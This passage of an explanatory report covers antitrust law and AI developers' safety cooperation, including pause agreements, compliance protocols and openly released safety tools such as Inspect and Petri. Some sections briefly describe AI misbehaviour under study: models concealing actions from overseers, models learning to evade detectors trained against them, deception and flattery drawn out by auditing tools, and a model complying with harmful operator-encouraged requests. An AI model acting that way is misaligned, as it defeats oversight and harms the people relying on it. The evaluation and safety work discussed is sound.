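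Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane confirmed the companies were already talking. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they intended to go ahead anyway. The Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

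Public statements can form an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking for higher ticket prices. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that joining a plan they knew the others had been invited to join was enough to form an agreement. But executives who say that a colleague is right about slowing down have not necessarily promised to do anything, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence that the companies then changed their release or training plans.

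The request for a waiver seems weaker evidence than the plaintiffs suggest. Careful companies ask whether something is lawful before they do it, and the law protects their right to lobby for an exemption. The plaintiffs accept that right and accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, so if the court finds an agreement, the argument will closely resemble the one the engineers lost in 1978.

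The claimed harm is that subscribers will get less for their money because the models will improve more slowly. An injunction requires only a threat of harm, but damages require some measure of it. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an agreement makes the service worth 5% less than it would have been for six months. The loss is

10,000,000 × $20 × 6 × 0.05 = $60 million

and treble damages would be $180 million. The difficulty is in the 5%, because nobody can observe how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay, when a slowdown could hardly have affected anyone's subscription.

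The companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. By early December, there appeared to be no published answer to the complaint and no ruling on it.

### What officials have said

Before the suit, officials had commented more mildly on cooperation between AI companies. At a conference in April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space", but without unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to "creative solutions" and said his staff discussed the problem every day. He would not comment on the joint effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

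By September the question went beyond sharing information. Three days after Amodei's essay, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and left AI policy to the president. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". His administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging".

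The EU's competition chief thinks competition between AI companies reduces the risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Amodei's view is roughly the opposite. The competition chief has a good case where customers can see the danger, since a hospital will avoid a model that invents drug doses. Her case is much weaker for a model that helps somebody make a weapon, because the customer may want that help. A senior American official quoted in the same report was more cautious, saying enforcers need to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

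None of these statements binds a court. As of early December 2026, no competition agency appears to have brought a case over joint AI safety work. The FTC could act sooner than private plaintiffs, because it can challenge an invitation to collude that no one has accepted. In 2006 it obtained an order against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to tell the company's only rival how they could end a price war. An essay that openly asks the government for permission is much easier to defend than that call. But even if an agency chose not to act, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue the companies, so Amodei's waiver would need a basis in legislation to protect them fully.

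The Defense Production Act already provides one such basis. It lets the president sponsor "voluntary agreements" between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 for medical supplies. An administration that calls the AI companies' request an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to offer them such an agreement.

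### Whether a coordinated pause could be lawful

The case for a coordinated pause is that AI is advancing faster than the research and regulation meant to make it safe, and that a developer that stops alone only gives up its lead. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking all developers to pause for six months, but no developer did. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

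Felstead compares three versions of a scheme in which a model's failure in a safety test sets off a pause. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but each has little reason to expect the others to stop. If they sign a formal agreement, they risk falling under the per se rule. In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The auditor might also look like the cinema operator in *Interstate Circuit*, who dealt with each distributor separately while each knew about the others.

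The conditions that make a pause credible also make it easy to prosecute. Developers need firm commitments, notice of each other's failures, inspections and some penalty for cheating, and a plaintiff would use each of these to prove the agreement and its terms. Even Anthropic's June statement has this problem. Its offer to stop if others stop is more useful than a vague expression of concern, but it is also much closer to an invitation to collude.

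A narrow pause would have the best chance in court. The companies could limit it to models that fail a published test for one dangerous ability, let an independent body decide when it ends, and exclude all other products. They would also need evidence that the danger was real, which the dentists lacked. A judge might then apply the rule of reason, but the companies would still have to show some benefit to competition, and it is hard to see what that would be. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He does not want a general exemption from antitrust law.

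The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel in November whether rivals who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. Its specialists mostly said no, but for different reasons. One feared that existing law might discourage some useful cooperation but saw little reason to add exceptions, since a standards body could deal with safety. Another thought business review letters suited the problem well but had limited confidence in today's agencies. The critic who cited *Professional Engineers* also warned that if safety could excuse harm to competition, other social goals would soon be used to excuse it too. At least one specialist would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

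One specialist who opposed an exemption thought the debate was about the wrong policy. The specialist argued that the government should regulate the major developers in advance, because they had already shown that their incentives would not keep AI safe. That would also avoid the antitrust problem, but it requires a government that wants to regulate.

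## Compliance protocols for joint safety research

Companies usually agree on rules for running a joint project before it starts, because a court may later read its agendas, minutes and attendance lists. Lawyers call these rules a compliance protocol. Most trade associations have one, mainly to stop members from discussing prices. AI developers seldom need to mention prices in a safety meeting, but an ordinary technical answer, such as why a safety tool fails on a new model, can reveal to competitors what a company is about to sell.

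Suppose developers A and B want to build a probe that detects when a model is hiding its actions from its overseers. They would first write down the project's purpose and a list of excluded subjects, then set rules for agendas, attendance and records.

### Purpose, exclusions and agendas

The written purpose should name the danger and what the partners will produce. "Build a probe for concealed actions and a test of its accuracy" is specific enough for a lawyer to check an agenda against, whereas "improve interpretability" would cover almost anything, including choosing better training data. The purpose should also state that each company decides alone whether to use the probe. The OpenInfra Foundation's *Appendix 9*, the antitrust policy of an open-source software consortium, similarly leaves members free to decide whether and how far to use what the foundation develops.

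Linux Foundation Europe's *Antitrust Policy* is a good starting point for the list of excluded subjects. The foundation hosts open-source projects on which competitors work together. Participants may not discuss prices, costs, market shares, bids or confidential strategy, "in fact or appearance". They also may not discuss a company's plans for the design, characteristics or introduction date of a particular product. A and B would need to add the size of unreleased models and the computing power reserved for training them. They should also add engineers' pay, because AI developers compete for staff.

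The ban on discussing planned "characteristics" conflicts with the project's purpose, because whether B's next model hides its actions is both a characteristic of that model and what the project is meant to study. A and B could freely discuss models already on sale and require a lawyer's permission to discuss later ones, but they would then learn about some faults only after customers had the product.

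Each company's lawyer should read the agenda a few days before the meeting, together with an engineer who can explain it. The lawyers would approve an item that compares two ways of training the probe on an open model. Anyone can download the model, so the discussion reveals nothing about either company's products. The better method might improve both companies' products, but a court would normally judge such joint development under the rule of reason.

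The lawyers would narrow an item on why the probe misses concealment in the companies' newest models. Under the original proposal, engineers would bring activations and training details from unreleased models. The lawyers could instead limit the item to models on sale, and have each company run the same test privately and report only the detection rate and the general kind of failure. But if the cause lies in company A's training data, company B's engineers cannot help find it.

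They would refuse an item asking both companies to promise never to use the probe as a training reward. The engineers have a good reason to propose this, since a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. But the promise would restrict how each company develops its products, and the project does not need it, because A's training cannot make the probe less reliable on B's models. The engineers could present their evidence of evasion instead.

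### Who may attend

The people who best understand why a model conceals things often help to train the next one. If developer A sends them to a joint project with developer B, B's explanation of a failure could influence A's product the next day without anyone copying a file. If A sends only researchers with no product work, less information leaks, but those researchers may not know whether the probe would work at full scale. They would also have to persuade their product colleagues to adopt a tool those colleagues had not helped test.

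The Frontier Model Forum's board consists mostly of policy and governance officers, such as OpenAI's head of national security policy, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). For information sharing, however, the Forum wants the teams that are directly building technical solutions. This makes sense for jailbreaks, because whoever receives a jailbreak report should be able to fix the fault. Sharing information about capabilities of concern with these teams is riskier, because their engineers learn how far a rival's model has progressed.

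Companies planning a merger often use a clean team as a compromise. A few people with no role in pricing or sales, often outside consultants, study both companies' confidential data and give managers only the conclusions that lawyers have cleared. A and B could each name four researchers who may examine failures in unreleased models. Those eight would not help train or launch products during the project or for six months afterwards. Everyone else would receive only the finished probe, its instructions and its error rates.

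Few people can do this work, and taking four of them off products for a year or more is expensive, so managers may be tempted to send whoever they can most easily spare. The six months also protect launch dates better than lessons about training data, because a launch date becomes harmless once the model is on sale, while a lesson may stay useful for years.

A clean team also cannot keep the method itself out of products, because A joined the project to make its own models safer. The team protects the private details that went into the method. A clean team is probably worth the expense only if A and B need to examine unreleased models. For work on open models, they could let product engineers attend and exclude the people who set prices and launch dates.

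### Lawyers, minutes and documents

A lawyer attends to stop improper conversations early. An antitrust specialist may not notice that the axis of a graph reveals the size of B's training run, so an engineer should check the slides first. The lawyer's presence does not protect the discussion from disclosure in court, because technical talk between rivals is not legal advice. Linux Foundation Europe also requires participants to object to an improper discussion, leave if it continues and have their objection recorded. A junior researcher may be the only person who notices the problem, so A and B should make it easy for junior researchers to object.

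Consortia differ on how much detail the minutes should contain. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, tried to keep the rules for its working groups light. The biggest change was to require high-level minutes on a template that begins with a legal disclaimer. Linux Foundation Europe requires accurate minutes and sends them to every participant. Brief minutes reveal little if they leak, but they are poor evidence that nobody mentioned a launch date. A and B could record who presented each item, what data they used and what the group decided, and attach the slides.

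The partners should keep project documents in a shared folder that logs who opens each file. A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even though lawyers often prefer to delete drafts on a schedule. After *Buist v. Anthropic*, the four defendants could not reasonably start routinely deleting records of their safety talks.

Before a result goes to a product team or the public, a reviewer from each company should check it for confidential information. The Forum has proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. Those tiers address misuse, so companies need a separate check for antitrust problems. For example, a competitor may be able to infer from the date of a test when a model will be ready, even though the date would not help a terrorist.

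Each company's reviewer should be able to remove only that company's secrets, and only within a fixed period, such as 30 days. In the smog case, car makers had agreed that any one of them could stop the others from publishing. A general veto over publishing results would give companies A and B the same power.

The protocol should set a date on which the project ends unless both companies renew it. At renewal, a lawyer who has not attended the meetings could compare recent agendas with the project's original purpose to see whether its scope has drifted.

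### What existing policies cover

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the main limits of the Forum's sharing agreement. It lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including threat detection, model evaluations and safeguards. Most are explicitly limited to safety and security. One permitted use, the safe development of models, includes generating synthetic data for fine-tuning to fix known safety gaps.

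Suppose developer B gives its rival A 500 jailbreaks written as fiction, under an agreement that permits "safety-specific" uses. A uses them to generate 10,000 examples and trains its main model to refuse such requests, which the agreement allows. A then adds harmless stories to the training data so that the model doesn't also refuse novelists. This is part of doing the safety training well, but it also makes the product better for novelists. Lawyers would have to judge whether adding the stories is still "safety-specific".

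The table compares these limits with the rules of two consortia. The MLCommons entry also draws on MLCommons' *Get Involved*, which describes the rights of affiliates, a class of member with limited access.

| Organisation | Firm rules | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members share three kinds of information and may use it in nine ways | When training stops being safety-specific, and how much to reveal about a dangerous capability |
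| MLCommons | Working groups keep minutes on a set template. Affiliates attend open groups silently and cannot join closed activities | How detailed the minutes should be |
| Linux Foundation Europe | No discussion of listed subjects. Participants follow agendas, and all technical standards are voluntary | Which technical details amount to a product plan |

The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* likewise covers membership, meetings and technical requirements, and leaves members free to make and sell any product. Open-source groups can comply with antitrust law more easily than the Forum because they do most of their work in public. Linux Foundation Europe opens technical participation to everyone and keeps confidential information out of its standards. An antitrust draft circulated at the IETF, which writes internet standards, relies on open procedures and a right of appeal to reduce antitrust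 risk.

The Frontier Model Forum cannot open a collection of working jailbreaks to everyone, so it depends more on private rules. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. Outsiders cannot check whether the arrangements do this, because the published limits cover subjects and uses but not attendance or minutes.

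OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear not to have published a protocol for their 2026 talks. They need a protocol more than the Forum does, because outsiders already suspect them of discussing the pace of development.

### What caution costs

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He did not ask for an exemption, and the Forum does not lobby.

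In spoken remarks quoted by Just Security, Meserole blamed antitrust law for members' reluctance to discuss identifying or countering distillation. The evidence needed to catch distillers is spread across many companies, so each sees only part of a campaign. Meserole also said that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

The caution did not stop all cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum. Comparing fraudulent accounts resembles ordinary fraud prevention, so companies that hesitate to do it are probably being too careful. But "countering" distillation could also mean agreeing to refuse the same customers, which could be a boycott, or to limit releases to trusted partners, which could be a restriction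 of output. Lawyers are right to be nervous about those conversations.

Just Security also argues that slow legal review deters busy researchers from asking to collaborate. In-house lawyers think the law is too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, and small companies find the reviews even harder to afford. The argument is plausible, but it relies partly on off-the-record remarks by employees and comes from supporters of the July bill. Companies may also blame antitrust law when they avoid cooperation for commercial reasons.

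Hanley and Rao disagree. They argue that until Washington provides "real leadership", companies can structure safety talks without an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

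The Forum's record supports them on information sharing. In its first year under the agreement, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols without an exemption. However, good structure protects a conversation much better than an agreement to delay a model. A and B could follow an agenda, record that agreement in accurate minutes and still break the law.

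Companies could reduce the delay by approving routine exchanges in advance. Lawyers could write a short form for reporting jailbreaks, with fields for the prompt, the affected released model and a suggested fix, and researchers could send it without further review. The Frontier Model Forum has done something similar. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other members, according to its announcement of the agreement. Companies could then reserve full agenda reviews for meetings about unreleased models or training methods, where a few days' delay does less harm.

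### Advance clearance

Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both agencies review only proposed conduct, so A and B could ask about their probe before starting, and attach the protocol. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already talking, so they could ask only about a new step.

A business review letter covers only the plan the companies described, and the Justice Department may later change its mind. The department can also decline to answer. It normally publishes both the request and the letter, but can withhold commercial secrets.

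The FTC's commissioners may give an opinion if the question is new and substantial or the public interest is significant. In other cases the agency's staff may give advice, which does not bind the commissioners. The FTC does not usually answer hypothetical questions or advise on conduct already under investigation. The commissioners can withdraw their opinion, but they will not pursue a company for relying on it in good faith if the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops the conduct promptly.

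The closest precedent is a letter from 2000, in which the Justice Department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to help energy companies share cybersecurity information. The department relied on the institute's promise to keep prices, purchasing and future product innovation out of the discussions. A and B could easily promise to exclude prices and purchasing, but excluding future product innovation would be much harder, because a better probe may be part of a future product.

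Both procedures often take months, according to Just Security. The Justice Department has previously aimed to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving everything it needs. During the 2020 pandemic, both agencies promised answers on urgent health projects within seven days, so the delay depends partly on how highly officials prioritize AI safety. A three-month wait is tolerable for an 18-month project but too long when developers need to respond to a jailbreak that already works.

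Neither a letter nor an opinion binds private plaintiffs, because Congress gave people injured by antitrust violations their own right to sue, which an agency cannot waive. A judge might still find the agency's reasoning persuasive, and one specialist surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought clearance could be useful for "giving comfort and setting limits".

Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit private plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. According to Just Security, it is generally unavailable for urgent AI work, which seldom has a formal contract. That objection is fair for a quick exchange between researchers, but not for a standing organisation such as MLCommons, which first notified the government in September 2020 and has since reported changes in its membership (Department of Justice, 2025). A and B will have a written agreement,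 so they should file a notification whether or not they also ask for a letter. They would have to disclose the participants and the project's purpose, which is a small burden if they are willing to defend the project publicly.

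## Releasing safety tools openly instead of working jointly

Company A could avoid much of that paperwork by building the probe alone and publishing it. Company B could then download and use the probe without meeting with A or telling A what it found. Several frontier developers and a British government institute have released safety tools this way since 2024, and at least one rival has built its own safety testing on these tools.

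### Why a release is not an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer doesn't violate it by giving away a safety tool, however much its competitors gain. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that Congress treated joint action more strictly than action by a single company because joint action reduces the number of companies making their own decisions. Releasing a tool doesn't reduce that number, since each competitor can still choose to use the tool, improve it or ignore it.

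A software licence is still a contract, and in *Wallace v. IBM* (2006) a programmer challenged one under antitrust law. He wanted to sell an operating system, and claimed that IBM, Red Hat and Novell had conspired against would-be sellers like him by distributing Linux under a licence that keeps it, and anything derived from it, free of charge. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because customers were getting more software for less money and the licence prevented the companies from raising the price later.

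Two licences common among AI safety tools restrict users even less. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar but also licenses the contributors' relevant patents. Neither limits a tool to safety work. No open-source licence could, because the standard definition of open source forbids restrictions on what the software is used for. The licence that A and B drafted for their method would therefore not qualify as open source.

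A loses its protection if it arranges the release with B. If both had planned to sell their probes but agreed to give them away instead, customers would be pleased, but two rivals would have agreed on a price. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court applied the per se rule even to doctors who had agreed on *maximum* fees. Companies can promote openness together without agreeing on prices. Technology companies formed an Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). A group like that would have an antitrust problem if its members agreed on what to give away or refuse to sell.

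A promise to publish if B does the same is also an agreement, even if nobody writes it down. Most such agreements would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, because the public gets two tools. A promise to hold both tools back until both companies are ready is more dangerous, because it would give each company a veto over the other's release, like the one American car makers allegedly had over one another's smog devices.

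Maintaining a tool jointly after its release can create a less obvious legal problem. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), American football teams licensed their logos through a company they had set up together, and argued that they were a single business. The Supreme Court disagreed, because each team still owned its logo and had its own interests. If A gives its probe to a foundation whose board includes A, B and C, a court could likewise treat some of the board's decisions as agreements among the three.

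Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation, applies to companies acting alone. A dominant developer might be sued under it for giving away a tool to bankrupt a company that sells a similar one. The plaintiff would usually have to show that the developer could recover its losses by charging more later, which is difficult when the released version stays free. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes safety software for online platforms, says that one of OpenAI's open releases "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

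### What developers have released

Britain's AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing models, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a dataset of prompts, "solvers" that put them to the model, sometimes with tools or a scaffold, and a scorer that grades the results. The same test runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation. AISI chose an MIT licence for Inspect to build trust and encourage wide participation, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024).

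More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, and METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of it. Frontier developers were among the early contributors, as Allaire noted in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. Inspect also helps people improve models. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* lists developing better scaffolds for agents among the uses of Inspect's companion collection of tests.

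Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that traces how a model reaches an answer. The first examples used small open models from Google and Meta. For the Google model, Anthropic replaced parts of the model with readable substitutes from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. Because Google DeepMind had released these openly, Anthropic did not have to negotiate with its competitor for them.

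That release soon led to joint work. By August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations had written a joint survey of the method. For one part, four teams divided up building and comparing 11 designs for the substitute. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, thought this would have taken a single team longer. Dividing up research counts as an agreement, so Section 1 applied again. The risk was low because the teams used open models and published the results.

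OpenAI released two safety classifiers under Apache 2.0 in October 2025. The user writes a policy, and the classifier reasons about whether text breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifiers are based on an internal tool, and safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. A shopping site could use the same classifiers to find fake reviews, or to label content for purposes unrelated to safety. The early testers that OpenAI names, such as Discord, are not rival frontier developers.

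OpenAI has also published data and code for measuring how easily a monitor can spot a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning, and hopes other frontier developers will report the same measure. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, so outsiders probably cannot repeat all of them.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, provides the clearest evidence of a rival using an openly released safety tool. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, invents a setting with emails and software tools, and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript for faults such as deception and flattery. In Anthropic's trials, models working for fictional companies sometimes tried to report their employers for dumping clean water into the ocean.

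The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026) describes an alignment audit that used an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0". xAI also used a flattery test from Anthropic and a persuasion game from OpenAI. The audit found that when the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with harmful requests in 32% of scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed the increase to the new model's better instruction following, which is otherwise a selling point.

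Petri's judge, like the graders of hacking tasks, could also supply a reward for training. xAI already uses a model as a judge to penalise bad behaviour during training, partly in environments designed to provoke that behaviour. xAI does not say whether those environments come from its version of Petri.

### Open release and joint ventures compared

| | Joint venture | Release by one company |
|---|---|---|
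| Legal risk | Usually low for the research, high for limits on products | Very low under Section 1, unless rivals arrange it |
| Who receives the capability spillover | The partners, at least at first | Everyone, after the maker's head start |
| Access to unreleased models | Possible, with a clean team | None for outsiders, but each developer can test its own |
| Incentive to invest | Partners share the cost and may keep a lead | The maker pays and rivals benefit |
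| Speed | Slow to start | Fast to start, but users must set the tool up themselves |

The main weakness of open release is that it gives companies less incentive to invest than joint work does. Suppose a tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $6 million to each of two companies. Either company would lose $4 million by building it alone and giving it away. If they split the cost, each would gain $1 million.

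Companies release safety tools even when they are expensive to make. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its own open models. Google benefits because outsiders study its models without pay. But a developer may not get improvements back, because permissive licences let users keep their changes private. xAI modified its version of Petri to make the scenarios more realistic, and calls the result an internal tool.

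Access to unreleased models matters more for safety. Anthropic ran its first comparison with Petri through public interfaces, so it could test only models that other companies had already released. B can run Petri on its own unreleased model and fix what it finds before launch, without A learning anything, but nobody outside B checks the result. Independent assessors could check it better than a competitor could. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms for four such assessors, including a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

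An open release can spread quickly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which added 70 scenarios, appeared on 22 January, and xAI reported results from a tool based on it on 7 April. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum had spent a year settling just the scope of its information-sharing agreement. But evaluators need more than the testing tool itself. They also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to track calls to other companies' models and a great deal of computing power. AISI published its Engineering Playbook because every team was building this infrastructure from scratch.

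### Who else gets the technique

Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel is hard to make against a safety tool that his own company can download. When a tool is released openly, a few leading developers can't be accused of sharing an advantage only among themselves, because every other developer gets the technique too, including those that take fewer precautions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of even the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as having "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Developers with no framework at all can also use openly released safety tools.

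Supporters of openness can reply that careless developers need safety tools most. This is a strong argument for releasing tests openly. A developer that runs a test such as Petri may find a fault that would otherwise have reached customers, and the test does not improve the model until somebody trains on it.

The argument is weaker for training methods. If A published its method for reducing false statements, a developer without jailbreak safeguards could build a model that gave more accurate answers to everyone, including people planning an attack. A could not take the method back after discovering the problem. Others might soon have found the method anyway, as was probably true of RLHF, but even a year's delay might be useful if safeguards improved in the meantime.

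Keeping the method between A and B would not clearly be safer, because it would extend the lead of the developers closest to building dangerous systems. If open release led to ten better products instead of two, a competition enforcer would welcome the difference, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would consider the other eight a harm.

An attacker can download an openly released classifier and practise against it until a prompt gets through. OpenAI's design reduces this problem a little, since each user supplies the policy and can keep it secret. But a government could also supply a policy against criticising the government.

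A company can also release a tool in stages. AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving a government institute early access gives no competitor an advantage. But if A gave early access only to B, the two would again share a head start over other developers, and a court might infer an agreement if B offered something in return.

Open release is therefore a good choice for testing frameworks and usually for separate classifiers. It is a doubtful choice for training methods, although a joint venture only reduces the spillover from them.

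### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic's first results with Petri help explain why the tool needed a more neutral owner. Anthropic tested 14 frontier models on 111 scenarios, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out best, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The company called the evaluation "very provisional", but competitors were unlikely to accept a ranking from a company whose own model came first.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that the industry would see its results as credible. It compared the move to giving the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. OpenAI co-founded the fund there that now holds the protocol, so competitors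 share in running it. Petri's handover was less sensitive because Meridian does not compete with Anthropic. Section 1 would matter more if rival developers jointly funded or directed Meridian.

The first question to come up again was who decides what the test measures. Petri's scenarios and scoring rules determine which behaviour counts as misaligned, so a company with influence over them could favour its own models. Control over contributions matters for the same reason. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the collection of tests that accompanies Inspect, now accepts code only from pre-approved contributors. This is a sensible way to maintain quality, but a smaller developer could reasonably complain if all the approved contributors worked for its largest competitors. It would still be better off than the heater manufacturer in *Radiant Burners*, because it could copy the code and run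 its own version.

Confidential information is a concern here too. Petri 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that runs tests with a product's real standing instructions and scaffold, so the model is less likely to detect the test. B can run these tests without revealing anything, but if it sends Meridian a transcript to report a bug, the transcript may describe an unreleased product. Meridian would then need some of the same rules as A and B's joint project, particularly if engineers from other developers also read bug reports.

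Relying on one tool can also reduce the variety of research. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo Research dropped its own framework partly to avoid duplicated work. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is also a founder at Meridian, which now develops Petri. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls Petri a leading tool and warns that automated auditing can be sensitive to the context the auditor receives. If most developers used the same auditor, they could all miss the same fault. Each developer could lawfully choose that auditor on its own, but an agreement to use no other would restrict competition between tests.

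The most serious question would arise if rivals agreed on a pass mark for releasing models. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could adopt Petri for free, but the fact that anybody can download the test would not make a promise to hold back models that failed any easier to defend.
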